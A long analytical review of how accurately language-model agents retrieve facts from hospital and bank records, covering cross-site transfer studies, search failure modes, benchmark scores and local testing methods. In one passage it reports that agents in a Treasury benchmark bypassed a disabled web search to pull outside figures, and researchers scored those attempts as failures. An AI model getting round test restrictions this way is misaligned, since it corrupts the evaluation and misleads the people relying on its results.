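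A hospital can explain its record-keeping habits to a language model in ordinary words, without retraining it. For example, it can tell an agent that "TCH" means Texas Children's Hospital, whereas the developer of a sepsis model would need to map the codes or refit the model.

These are good reasons not to expect agents to fail as badly as version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did at some hospitals. But some causes of failure lie in the records themselves, such as local codes, scattered diagnoses and notes that were never written, and those causes remain. The reasons also apply fully only to models that haven't been tuned to one hospital, and there is a strong incentive to tune. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026), Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B labeled symptoms in clinical notes with an F1 of 0.75 as released and 0.92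 after training on annotated notes. A hospital that wants the extra accuracy gets a model partly fitted to the training notes, which makes it more comparable to the sepsis models.

### Tuned models at a second hospital

Dai and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They trained several models to read discharge summaries and assign ICD-10-CM codes, the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Coding staff normally do this work. The training set was 100,656 summaries from Kaohsiung, dated 2019 to 2021. They then tested the models, without retraining, on Kaohsiung summaries from late 2024 and on Taitung summaries from 2021 and 2022. BioMistral is a medical language model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three models in the table use older designs.

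| Model | F1 at Kaohsiung, 2024 | F1 at Taitung |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.764 | 0.626 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| BiGRU | 0.501 | 0.184 |
| BERT | 0.421 | 0.115 |

BioMistral lost 18% of its score and BiGRU lost 63%. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models of BioMistral's type are more robust to a change of hospital. BioMistral did hold up better than BiGRU and BERT, but PLM-ICD, an older model designed for this task, lost only 15%. However, the precision and recall listed for PLM-ICD at Kaohsiung would give an F1 of 0.704, not the listed 0.678, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint. If the F1 was 0.704, PLM-ICD's loss was 19%, about the same as BioMistral's. BioMistral still had the highest score of the four models at Taitung, but mainly because it started from a higher score.

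The change of hospital seems to have mattered more than the passage of time. On summaries from Kaohsiung, the source of its training data, BioMistral scored 0.786 for the same period as that data and only 0.022 lower for later years.

Some of the errors at Taitung arose because staff used codes that never appeared in the training data, including one for a personal history of COVID-19. These errors had little to do with writing style. A model trained to produce codes from examples has difficulty producing a code absent from those examples. A general agent that can look up a code list should do better with such codes.

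Dai and colleagues also blame the way Taitung scatters diagnoses across the summary. The version of BioMistral in the table read only the discharge diagnosis section, so a version that read every section should have done much better at Taitung. It gained only 0.010 there, compared with 0.015 at Kaohsiung. It may have learned from Kaohsiung's summaries that the other sections rarely mattered, or scattered diagnoses may be a smaller part of the problem than the researchers think.

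Deng and colleagues found a much smaller drop, even though the records seem to have changed much more. They tuned Mistral-24B to recognise six common conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, in German-language records from a sleep clinic in Bern. Its average F1 across the six conditions was 0.92 on 250 records from Bern and 0.88 on 250 English discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database MIMIC-III.

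Most of that drop came from lower recall, and the labels may explain part of it. Doctors had read and labelled the Bern records, but the labels for the American summaries came from billing codes. If a patient's bill included high blood pressure and the summary never mentioned it, the model was marked as missing a condition it could not have found. The hospital, language, specialty and source of labels all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the 0.04 drop was due to the hospital. Such a small total drop is still encouraging, but the questions were fairly easy, since diabetes has much the same name everywhere.

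Standard names may be enough for even a simple method to work across hospitals. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) used logistic regression, a basic statistical method, to decide whether a note confirmed that a patient had heart failure. The inputs were diagnosis codes, medications and counts of phrases such as "CHF" and "no CHF". The method had an AUROC of 0.927 when trained at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess, and 0.968 in the other direction. Both hospitals are in Boston, and the researchers appear to have drawn up the list of phrases using notes from both, so the test was easier than it sounds. But doctors at both hospitals write "CHF" for heart failure, and differences in documentation may not matter much for a fact like that.

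### Models that nobody tuned

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that fitting to one hospital isn't the whole problem. If it were, an untuned model should do about equally well everywhere. Xu, Liu and colleagues sorted patients' online messages to a Chinese hospital into eight kinds of request, such as renewing a prescription or explaining a test result. They then did the same with 497 messages from Haodf, a national consultation website.

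A small model trained on the hospital's messages fell from an F1 score of 0.680 to 0.582. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that had seen no examples from either source, fell from 0.585 to 0.389. HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model, fell from 0.595 to 0.390. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 0.190, but 0.390 matches the results table and its confidence interval.) The two models that weren't trained on the hospital's messages lost about twice as much as the one that was.

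An untuned model has not been fitted to any hospital's messages, so its performance must have dropped because the Haodf messages were harder for it to sort. One reason may be that the researchers derived their eight categories from the first hospital's messages, and the categories fitted the website's messages less well. Sepsis models also fail for other reasons, but a user at the second site would get worse answers whatever the cause. This evidence applies only loosely to chart search, because patients' messages are short and informal, and both general models had only 7 billion parameters and were far less capable than the models hospitals now use in agents.

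*AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the agents in question. The researchers gave agents 19 or more tools for searching a patient database and asked them to predict clinical decisions, such as which diagnoses a patient would receive or which drugs a doctor would order. The main test used common conditions from MIMIC-IV. A second test used rare conditions from MIMIC-IV, and a third used MIMIC-III, whose tables have a different layout. The figures below are F1 scores for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, running a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

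| Task | MIMIC-IV, common | MIMIC-IV, rare | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Lab tests | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.142 |
| Microbiology | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.187 |
| Prescriptions | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Procedures | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.012 |
| Transfers | 0.277 | 0.220 | 0.327 |
| Average | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.132 |

The average fell by only 0.027 on MIMIC-III because the agent improved on four of the six tasks, which largely offset its almost complete failure at procedures. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that failure. The advantage of Liao and colleagues' improved agent over the basic agent also shrank, from 0.053 on common conditions to 0.023 on MIMIC-III.

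MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston medical centre, so the test measures the effect of changing the database but not the hospital. The tasks are also closer to forecasting than to finding facts, and the scores are so low that small differences between them mean little. Liao and colleagues ran stronger models on the common conditions, where Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.250 with the basic agent, but their results for the other two tests cover only Qwen3-30B. A stronger model might adapt to a new table layout much more easily.

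### Rare but serious facts

Thakkar and colleagues built their system to follow 13 symptoms in patients with vagus nerve stimulators, implants that treat epilepsy and depression. They tested it on notes from 23 of these patients and from 6 who had had other surgery. For most symptoms, the scores were not much lower for the second group. F1 for seizures, for example, was 0.98 on the first group's notes and 0.91 on the second's.

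Sensitivity for suicidal thoughts, however, was 1.00 in the implant patients and 0.80 in the surgical patients, which means the system missed one in five of the surgical notes that recorded such thoughts. These misses barely lower the headline scores, because those scores weight each answer by how common it is, and in most notes the right answer for most symptoms is "absent".

Both groups of notes came from a single academic medical centre, so they compare kinds of patient, not hospitals. With only six surgical patients, one person's notes could account for the whole gap. The smallest of the three models the researchers trained did better on the surgical notes (0.50 against 0.30), which is another reason not to read much into the exact figures. But the problem with averages doesn't depend on the exact figures. If an agent moves to a new hospital and its overall score stays the same, it may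 still have become worse at the facts that matter most.

### Site-specific instructions

Palacios and colleagues measured how much local instructions can help, using 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of these details when its instructions listed only the standard legal categories of identifier. Sixty-one of the missed details were local, mostly abbreviations for institutions and names of buildings.

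The researchers then added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions, with examples. The number of missed local identifiers fell from 61 to 13. Overall recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975, but precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807 because the model also began to remove ordinary clinical text. A third version of the instructions added examples of text to leave alone, which raised precision to 0.829 and lowered recall slightly, to 0.969.

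These gains are in-sample, because the researchers wrote the new instructions to cover errors the model had made on the same 100 notes. The gain might be smaller on new notes from the same hospital, and the researchers did not test the instructions at another hospital. The instructions also didn't suit every one of the eight models. Recall for MiniMax M2.5 dropped by 0.141 when it got the list of local identifiers.

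The figures may understate the benefit, because the hospital's annotators had overlooked many local identifiers and the scoring counted a model as wrong when it correctly removed them. After an expert corrected the annotations on 10 notes, recall on those notes was 0.847 with the standard instructions and 0.980 with the local ones. The researchers had picked the 10 notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, so the gap over all the notes is probably smaller.

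Language models can take local instructions, which is a real advantage but a weak reason to skip local testing. Palacios and colleagues could write useful instructions only because they had first looked at what the model missed at their hospital. Changing vendors wouldn't have avoided this work, since local identifiers were prominent among the details that all four of the best models missed.

An agent that searches needs more of this work than a de-identification model does. A de-identification model needs only the note it is given, and a reviewer can check the output against that note. When a search agent misses a document because the hospital has an unusual name for it, the document doesn't appear in the results, so only someone who knows it exists can notice the error.

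### What carries over to banks

All of this evidence comes from health care, so what follows about banks is an analogy, based on what their records are probably like.

Banks have their own equivalents of "TCH", such as product codes, branch numbers and internal names for forms. Their templates also differ, so one bank's credit memo may list exceptions on the first page and another's in an appendix. A general model could probably handle much of this if someone gave it a glossary, as Palacios and colleagues did. Some documents, such as passports, should be easy anywhere because they look the same whichever bank scanned them, much as doctors at different hospitals all write "CHF".

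Mergers may be a bigger problem. A bank that has bought three others may hold client files in four styles, some of them in old systems that nobody has fully converted. If a site is defined as a place and a time, a single bank can contain several sites. *AgentEHR* changed the layout of the tables within one institution, and the agent lost almost all of its ability at one task. Because the institution stayed the same, the result is weak evidence about different hospitals, but it is more relevant to a bank with several record layouts. A bank that tests an agent on files it created shouldn't assume that the result holds for files it acquired.

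Suppose the bank's policy requires a form that names a company's owners, and an acquired bank recorded the same information on a form with a different title. An agent that searches for the current title finds nothing and reports a false exception. This wastes time, but the employee has a fair chance of noticing the mistake when they look for the form. The agent might also accept an old form that lacks something the current policy requires. It would then report no exception, and the employee would have little reason to look.

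Banks also differ in what their policies count as an exception, whereas the answer to the doctor's question about penicillin doesn't depend on the hospital. One bank might require a current passport at every review, while another might need only one that was valid when the client opened the account. A passport that had expired since then would be an exception only at the first bank, so an agent's score at one bank would be a poor guide to its score at the other, even if their client files were identical.

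## How reliably do agents find the right facts in hospital and bank records?

Language models with access to patient records find most of the facts needed to answer a question, but still miss many. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues tested an agent in Munich on the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. It agreed with specialists 79.6% of the time. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues tested nine models on notes from Stanford, and the best included 78% of the facts in the reference answers. There seems to be no comparable public figure for bank client files.

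### How a search fails

An agent can go wrong at any point between the question and the answer. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) traced several failures step by step on Boston hospital records in FHIR format, and other studies give more examples.

- Wrong query: An agent in the Boston test had to count the entries for one patient's ostomy output, which is waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening. It searched the patient's procedures, found no match and answered 0. The right answer was 68, because the database stored these measurements as observations.
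- Wrong date range: When a task calls for the latest result, the model has to guess how far back to look, which is how the date-range errors at Keio typically arose.
- Missed synonym or abbreviation: In the Munich records, 31% of lab tests appeared under two or more names. Codes cause the same problem. One agent in the Boston test looked up a patient's respiratory rate by its standard LOINC code and found nothing, because the data used a local code.
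- Unindexed document: A hospital assistant in Brussels left out pathology results because the hospital had not indexed them correctly, according to Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. Scans are also at risk, because a scan has no searchable text until some software reads it.
- Superseded document: A treatment plan from March may list a drug that the doctors dropped in April. The Munich agent had explicit rules for this. It preferred the most recent document, and it trusted a record that a patient had received a drug over a plan to give it.
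- Wrong patient or client: Hospital tests usually tell the agent which patient to search, so they don't measure this error. It may matter more at a bank, where a parent company and its subsidiary can have nearly the same name.
- Misread passage: An agent in the Boston test had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug. It retrieved all 77 medication requests, but the drug names were in separate, linked entries. The agent looked for the name in the wrong field and answered 0 instead of 1.

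Agents can also stop searching too soon. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis. Models that collected more of the available information were usually more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be partly because stronger models are better at both collecting information and diagnosing.

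When a search fails, the agent often reports that it found nothing, which is sometimes the correct answer. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept questions with an empty answer, which make up about 24% of their test, so an agent whose searches all failed could score about 24% by always reporting nothing. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) describes a related problem in which FHIR agents given extra guidance completed more tasks successfully but became worse at recognising charts with insufficient evidence. An agent that finds nothing will call the evidence insufficient and may be right by accident, while one that finds some records may misinterpret them.

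### How misses add up

Suppose an answer depends on five documents and the agent finds each one 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all five is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ = 0.77

To find all five 95% of the time, the agent would have to find each one about 99% of the time. It also has to read them correctly, and if it does that 90% of the time, the chance of a right answer falls to 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.70.

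In practice, misses are often not independent. If all five documents have the same unusual title, a single bad query can miss all of them. In the extreme case where the agent finds either everything or nothing, it finds all five 95% of the time. So 77% may underestimate how often the agent finds all five, but when misses cluster, incomplete answers leave out more documents.

Five is a realistic number, since the median reference answer in the Stanford test contained five facts (though several facts can come from one note). Agents also do worse on questions that draw on several documents. The Munich agent scored 86.1% on questions that a single record could answer and 79.5% on questions that combined several documents or dates. It scored 65.1% when it had to apply a set of criteria, for example to decide whether a patient qualified for a particular cell therapy. In the Stanford test, the share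 of facts that agents included was 20 percentage points lower when a question needed evidence from several places in the record. Harder reasoning probably explains some of these gaps, so they don't measure compounding alone.

### Results on hospital records

*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 424 of the FHIR-AgentBench questions. *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (Vithanage, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used nursing notes from 40 Australian aged-care homes. The table gives each study's best result from a model the researchers had not trained for the task.

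| Study | Records | Model | Test size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 patients, Boston | o4-mini | 2,931 questions | 50% correct |
| Knorr and colleagues | The same 100 patients | GLM-5 | 424 questions | 59% correct |
| Moll and colleagues | 100 patients, Munich | gpt-oss-120b | 469 questions | 79.6% agreement with specialists |
| Cahoon and colleagues | 68 patients, Stanford | Claude Opus 4.7 | 508 questions | 78% of facts included |
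| Vithanage and colleagues | Aged-care notes, Australia | Llama-3.1-8B | 600 test items | About 94% accuracy |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. None of these studies includes Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer and more capable, so current systems may do better. But a stronger model may help less than hoped. At Stanford, Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small model, included about 74% of the facts, not far behind Claude Opus 4.7.

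In the Keio test, which has no single score, Masayoshi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 ten times on each task for eight patients with a drug-resistant blood infection. The model was always right about body weight, the species of bacteria and current antibiotics, but it got one patient's white blood cell count wrong in 5 of 10 runs. The hardest task was to count the days of treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin after blood cultures became negative, and for some patients the model got this wrong all ten times. Repeating the question and comparing the answers wouldn't have revealed those errors.

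In FHIR-AgentBench, the average patient has about 9,000 FHIR entries. An o4-mini agent that could run repeated searches retrieved 71% of the relevant entries but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. When it could also write code to filter and count the entries, it retrieved 68% of the relevant ones and answered 50% of the questions correctly.

Newer models did somewhat better in Knorr and colleagues' set-up, where o4-mini scored 47%, Gemini 3 Flash 52% and GLM-5 59%. Training made a much bigger difference. Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from 20% to 77% after the researchers trained it on similar questions using the same FHIR server, rewarding each correct answer. It had learned how that server stores information. The training and test questions appear to concern the same 100 patients, so the 77% score doesn't show how well the model would do at another hospital.

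Written rules can also help, without any training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B reusable rules drawn from earlier attempts at tasks in a simulated record system, and its success rate rose by 23 percentage points (*Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*).

### Whether agents beat simpler search

Moll and colleagues compared an agent with three simpler systems, all using the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent scored 79.6%. A system that loaded as much of the record as would fit into the model scored 75.8%, a RAG system that could repeat its searches scored 75.4%, and a basic RAG system scored 71.5%. The researchers attribute the agent's higher score to its structured reasoning.

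Most of the agent's lead seems to have come from a library of written instructions on things like local abbreviations, drug names and how to resolve contradictions. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%, barely ahead of the system that simply loaded the record. Removing any other component the researchers tested, such as the planning step or the date filters, lowered the score by at most 0.4 points. The simpler systems never received the library, so the test doesn't show how much it would have helped them.

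The Stanford results are similar. Claude Opus 4.7 included 8 percentage points fewer of the facts when it worked as an agent than when the software just loaded the most recent notes. The agent could search only by keyword. RAG that matched passages by meaning did at least as well as loading recent notes and processed 69% less text.

Search is most useful for long records. When the oldest relevant fact lay far back in a Stanford chart, the share of facts found by loading recent notes fell by 16 percentage points, while the search methods showed no significant drop. For the ten Munich patients with the longest records, the agent scored 75%, compared with 62% for loading the record. Ten patients is too few to trust the size of that gap, but an advantage for the agent makes sense because those records may be too long to fit into the model.

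### What kinds of errors they make

In the Stanford test, the models omitted far more facts than they made up. In a sample of 50 answers that researchers checked, the records supported 99.2% of the facts. For example, when asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed episodes from December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022. An enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis was normal during those later admissions, which could change what a doctor suspects this time.

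Some of the apparent omissions are differences of interpretation. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 questions and wrote other valid answers where they could, for example with a narrower time frame. Scoring each response against the answer that fit it best raised the share of facts included by 12 percentage points on average. Choosing the best of several scores can only raise the result, so this correction favors the agents. The researchers also counted every fact equally, so omitting a drug reaction lowered the score no more than omitting a scan date.

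In Munich, a senior blood specialist graded every answer in one run that differed from the reference answer. The agent made 57 errors on 469 questions (12.2%), and 33 of them were clinically significant. The specialists who wrote the reference answers disagreed with each other on 64 questions (13.6%), but only 12 of those disagreements were clinically significant. The agent was wrong about as often as the specialists disagreed, but its errors were more often clinically significant. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the same doctor had drafted the questions and settled the specialists' disagreements.

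Serious errors were about as common on easy questions as on hard ones. The agent made 14 on the 200 single-record questions (7%) and 7 on the 90 hardest (8%). A doctor who checks the agent's work only on complicated questions would miss many serious errors.

Griot and colleagues studied how an assistant was adopted in daily use, but didn't measure its accuracy. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B inside Epic at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. After a month's trial with 28 doctors, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations between May and October 2025. During the trial, doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. They gave a reason for 16 of the negative ratings, and the most common was omission, with 6. Doctors can report only the omissions they notice, so the real number is probably higher.

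The assistant's design makes some omissions unavoidable. The software, rather than the model, picks which patient documents to load, so the assistant is closer to a chatbot that answers questions about one patient's chart than to an agent that chooses its own searches. The software loads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, up to 50,000 characters in total, and the 10 most recent from a regional network. The median patient in the Stanford test had 400 notes.

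The 94% score from the aged-care homes is weak evidence that agents can find the right facts in records, because the model, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't have to find anything in a resident's chart. It labelled notes for signs of frailty, malnutrition and agitation, using definitions and example phrases that it retrieved from reference material. The researchers built that material from the same annotated dataset as the tests, which would inflate the score if the material included any test notes.

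In that study, replacing the retrieval toolkit LangChain with another, LlamaIndex, cut accuracy by 47% when the prompt contained three examples and by 12% when it contained none or five. The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers had adapted LangChain to split clinical notes at natural breaks but left LlamaIndex on its default setting. Still, the result suggests that a hospital could lose a lot of accuracy through a setting unrelated to its choice of model.

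### Tests on public financial documents

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test in finance, uses government accounts. It tested ten agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes from the US Treasury, the oldest from 1793. The answer to each question was one exact number. The agent had to find the right file in a simulated Dropbox folder, read the page with text-recognition software and report the number.

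Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The weakest agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 16.7%. Opus got all three attempts right on only 45.7% of the questions.

Finding the right volume was the easy part of the task, and agents usually did it within a minute. Dropbox could match these scans only by file name, but the names were informative. Searching would be much harder at a bank whose old scans have names like "scan_0417".

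The agents' most common mistake was misreading a digit. One question concerned a 1945 balance in which a faint 8 looked like a 6. In 30 attempts, the agents gave the same wrong number 16 times and the right one 11 times. They could have caught the error by checking the figure against the table's totals. In 72 of the 700 pairings of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times, the same problem as in the Keio test.

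The two leading agents also failed differently. When Argon gave a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Opus, but more than a quarter of Argon's attempts ran out of time without an answer. A bank might prefer Argon's behaviour, because a missing answer is easier for an employee to notice than a wrong digit.

### Tests on internal company records

Most tests that resemble a bank's internal work use invented records. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses 698 documents for an imaginary bank, which language models wrote and people then edited. An agent had to talk to a simulated customer, find the relevant rules and make the right changes to the customer's accounts. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. The highest share of tasks that any agent completed in all four attempts was 13.4%.

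Tasks needed 18.6 documents on average. If an agent found each one 95% of the time, independently, it would find them all about 39% of the time. The agents also had to follow complicated policies through a long conversation. Even when the researchers gave them the right documents from the start, the best score was only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026), which uses the same tasks, still puts the best published results at around 25%. It says the decisive factor is knowledge that a model doesn't already have. That seems too strong, since agents often failed even when they had the right documents. The 25% figure also isn't an estimate of how often an agent would find the exceptions in a file, because the imaginary bank's documents are closer to a policy manual than to client files, and many failures involved actions.

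Agents that take actions can fail even after they reach the right decision. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four models through 1,600 attempts at tasks in two simulated banks. Some agents charged a fee twice or made a payment while approval was still pending, which an agent that can only read records can't do.

The answer to a question about a client may also be in an unlikely place. In one example from *Era by Eon* (2026), which tests agents on a computer-generated company, the credit field in the customer's contract is zero, but the relevant fact is a remark at the end of one of 23 recorded calls. An agent that checked only the contract would give a wrong answer with an accurate citation. The correct answer is certain because a program created the company, but *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that there is no real company to compare it with.

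Tests on real internal records are rare. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from workplace sessions in which staff had used agents. The best score on a checked subset of 120 tasks was 0.663, from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. This score is only loosely relevant to searching client files, because it measures the quality of finished files as well as the facts in them, and the records don't come from a bank.

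An agent that finds the right facts in private records can still leak sensitive ones. *CI-Work* (2026) uses simulated emails, chats and calendars to measure what share of the necessary information an agent passes on and whether it also reveals sensitive information. An agent that forwarded everything would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) covers a less obvious leak, in which an agent reveals the contents of private company files through its web searches. For example, if an agent reads about a client's planned takeover and searches the web for both companies' names, the search may reveal the plan.

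Banks and their supervisors have published little about accuracy. Hong Kong's banking supervisor reported on the first group of banks to try generative AI in its supervised trials (HKMA, 2025). According to a summary on MEXC, users rated 86% of the outputs favourably and found more than 70% of AI-generated credit assessments useful. These figures reflect users' opinions, and a banker who likes a credit assessment may not know what it left out.

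Vendors' figures also don't establish how reliably agents find the right facts. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) report in *FinRAG-12B* that their model for answering banking questions, developed mainly at the software company Backbase, beat GPT-4.1 at supporting its answers with citations. But GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and their training made the model slightly worse at citations than the version they started from.

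### Why public scores can mislead

The Munich agent scored 84.9% on 89 questions about 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from Boston, compared with 79.6% on the Munich hospital's own records. With so few patients, the gap could be chance. The questions, which the researchers wrote for a myeloma clinic, may also have been easier to answer from the Boston records. There, the correct answer to the simplest ones was "no" 72.5% of the time, and an agent that finds nothing tends to get such questions right.

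Test scores may also overstate how well agents find facts in private records. Models train on public text, which may include a test's documents or even its answers. Agents can also look up answers during a public-records test, but a bank's client file usually has no outside copy to find. In the Treasury test, web search was off, but agents could still reach the internet by other means. In 13 attempts that would otherwise have passed, they used figures from outside the archive, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures.

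Rupawalla and Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping their tasks private, but then outsiders can't check the tasks. Cahoon and colleagues instead designed their system to generate new questions from new records. Qwen 3.5 27B included 73% of the facts on the original Stanford questions and 70% on a new set from 2026 admissions.

Public tests also tend to use tidier data than a hospital or bank has. Lee and colleagues removed questions that the FHIR data couldn't answer and added hints to others, such as a reminder to allow for differences in capitalization. Tambi and colleagues replaced the answer pages in three tasks with sharper images because the originals were unreadable. These are sensible ways to make a test fair, but an institution's own archive will still contain unreadable pages.

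Tests also usually give agents tools that work. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) reran 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions with five kinds of fault in the tools that read the record. GPT-OSS answered 133 of 500 correctly without a safeguard called MedGuard, and 187 with it. Two of the other three models gained little or nothing from the safeguard.

Finally, researchers often write the question after they know the answer. At Stanford, a language model extracted facts from a patient's notes, then wrote questions that those facts could answer. Doctors judged the phrasing realistic in only 73% of the questions. As in Mikkelsen's test, borrowing the record's wording makes the search easier, but a doctor who doesn't yet know what a chart contains can't do that. In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), systems that retrieved records first did better on questions in clinicians' language than on the same questions in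 patients' language, probably because the clinicians' terms were closer to the record's.

Public scores can also understate how well an agent would do at a particular institution. The Stanford test included only patients with at least 100 earlier notes, and some of the Treasury scans are so coarse that even people struggle to read them. A clinic with short charts, or a bank whose files have been digital from the start, might get better results on simple questions than these tests suggest.

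## How should an institution test an agent on its own records?

Public scores can overstate or understate how well an agent will perform on an institution's records, so the institution has to test the agent on those records. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for clinical prediction models. It proposes recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model before using it and repeatedly while it is in use, rather than treating one external validation as decisive.

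Youssef and colleagues argue that an external validation supports a claim about only one population, at one facility, during one period. Researchers often choose outside data because it is available, so it usually doesn't represent the places that later buy the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital delivers care, and Youssef and colleagues would wonder how a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also don't think a hospital can rely on a test at a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and workflows.

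The further claim that external validation may not be necessary seems too strong. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, while agreeing that no tool is ever "fully validated". Outside results also take little effort for a buyer to use. A hospital choosing among five products can't run a full local test of each, but it can rule out one that did badly elsewhere.

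Another option is to build models that transfer better. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found only 18 papers on how to do this. One of the methods combined models from several databases. It ranked patients better on a new database, but its risk estimates there remained poor, so a hospital would still have needed a local test.

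### Choosing questions and records

The institution should start by listing the questions it expects staff to ask, such as whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin or which exceptions a client's file contains. It should include several wordings of each, since *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) names consistent answers to equivalent questions as one condition for clinical use.

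The institution then samples records by department, site, age and format. A simple random sample would consist mostly of recent digital records from the busiest departments, with few old scans or files from an acquired bank. It would also contain few of the rare facts that matter most. If 1 chart in 100 records a severe drug reaction, a random sample of 300 charts would include about three such charts. The institution should therefore add more of them, and weight the results by how common each type of record is when it calculates an overall score.

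The test should include questions whose right answer is "not in the record." Someone has to read the whole file to confirm that answer. The institution should score these questions separately, because an agent can get them right when its search fails, which would raise its overall score.

Invented records are easier to share but can give misleading results. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, includes a comparison by TORTUS AI, whose software writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. The company measured the share of passages in the notes that went beyond the software's intended purpose. A safety filter reduced that share by about 86% on invented data, from 2.2% to 0.3%, but by only about 55% in real use, from 2.9% to 1.3%.

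### Agreeing on the answers

Working separately, two experts should use the full record to answer each question and note which documents support their answers. A third expert should settle disagreements. This produces a reference set, a collection of questions about real local records with agreed answers. Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg built a similar set for diagnosis. According to *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels reviewed 300 records there, with a tie-break procedure for part of the set.

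Dropping the questions on which experts disagree can make a test too easy. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* kept only the labels that both reviewers had chosen, and acknowledges that this may have excluded ambiguous cases. In the Munich myeloma test, the same rule would have removed 64 of 469 questions, probably including many of the hardest.

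The supporting documents matter because an agent can reach the right answer from the wrong facts. For example, a tool at Changi General Hospital in Singapore summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended follow-up. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a test on about 100 reports that compared eight extracted facts and the final recommendation with experts' answers. The recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact was wrong, because several criteria could lead to the same advice. For another patient, the same mistake might have changed the advice.

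An agent has more steps that can go wrong in this way. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) recommends that experts review the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool calls, and that tests include cases the agent should pass to a person.

Scoring hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many testers use another language model as a judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) advises comparing the judge's scores with physicians' scores on local cases to check whether the judge agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. A judge may favour long answers or answers from its own model family.

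NHS England ran the same hospital notes 500 times through a summarising tool and the judge that scored its summaries. The completeness scores varied widely, so a hospital that relied on one run could mistake this noise for a real change in how much the tool omits.

### Setting limits by severity

The institution should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. The limits below are only illustrations.

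| Severity | Error on the doctor's question | Error on the bank's question | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Misses a life-threatening reaction | Misses a loan above the policy limit | None in 300 cases |
| Moderate | Gives the wrong year for a reaction | Reports a form as missing when it is on file | 5% |
| Minor | Lists the same reaction twice | Cites the right document but the wrong page | 10% |

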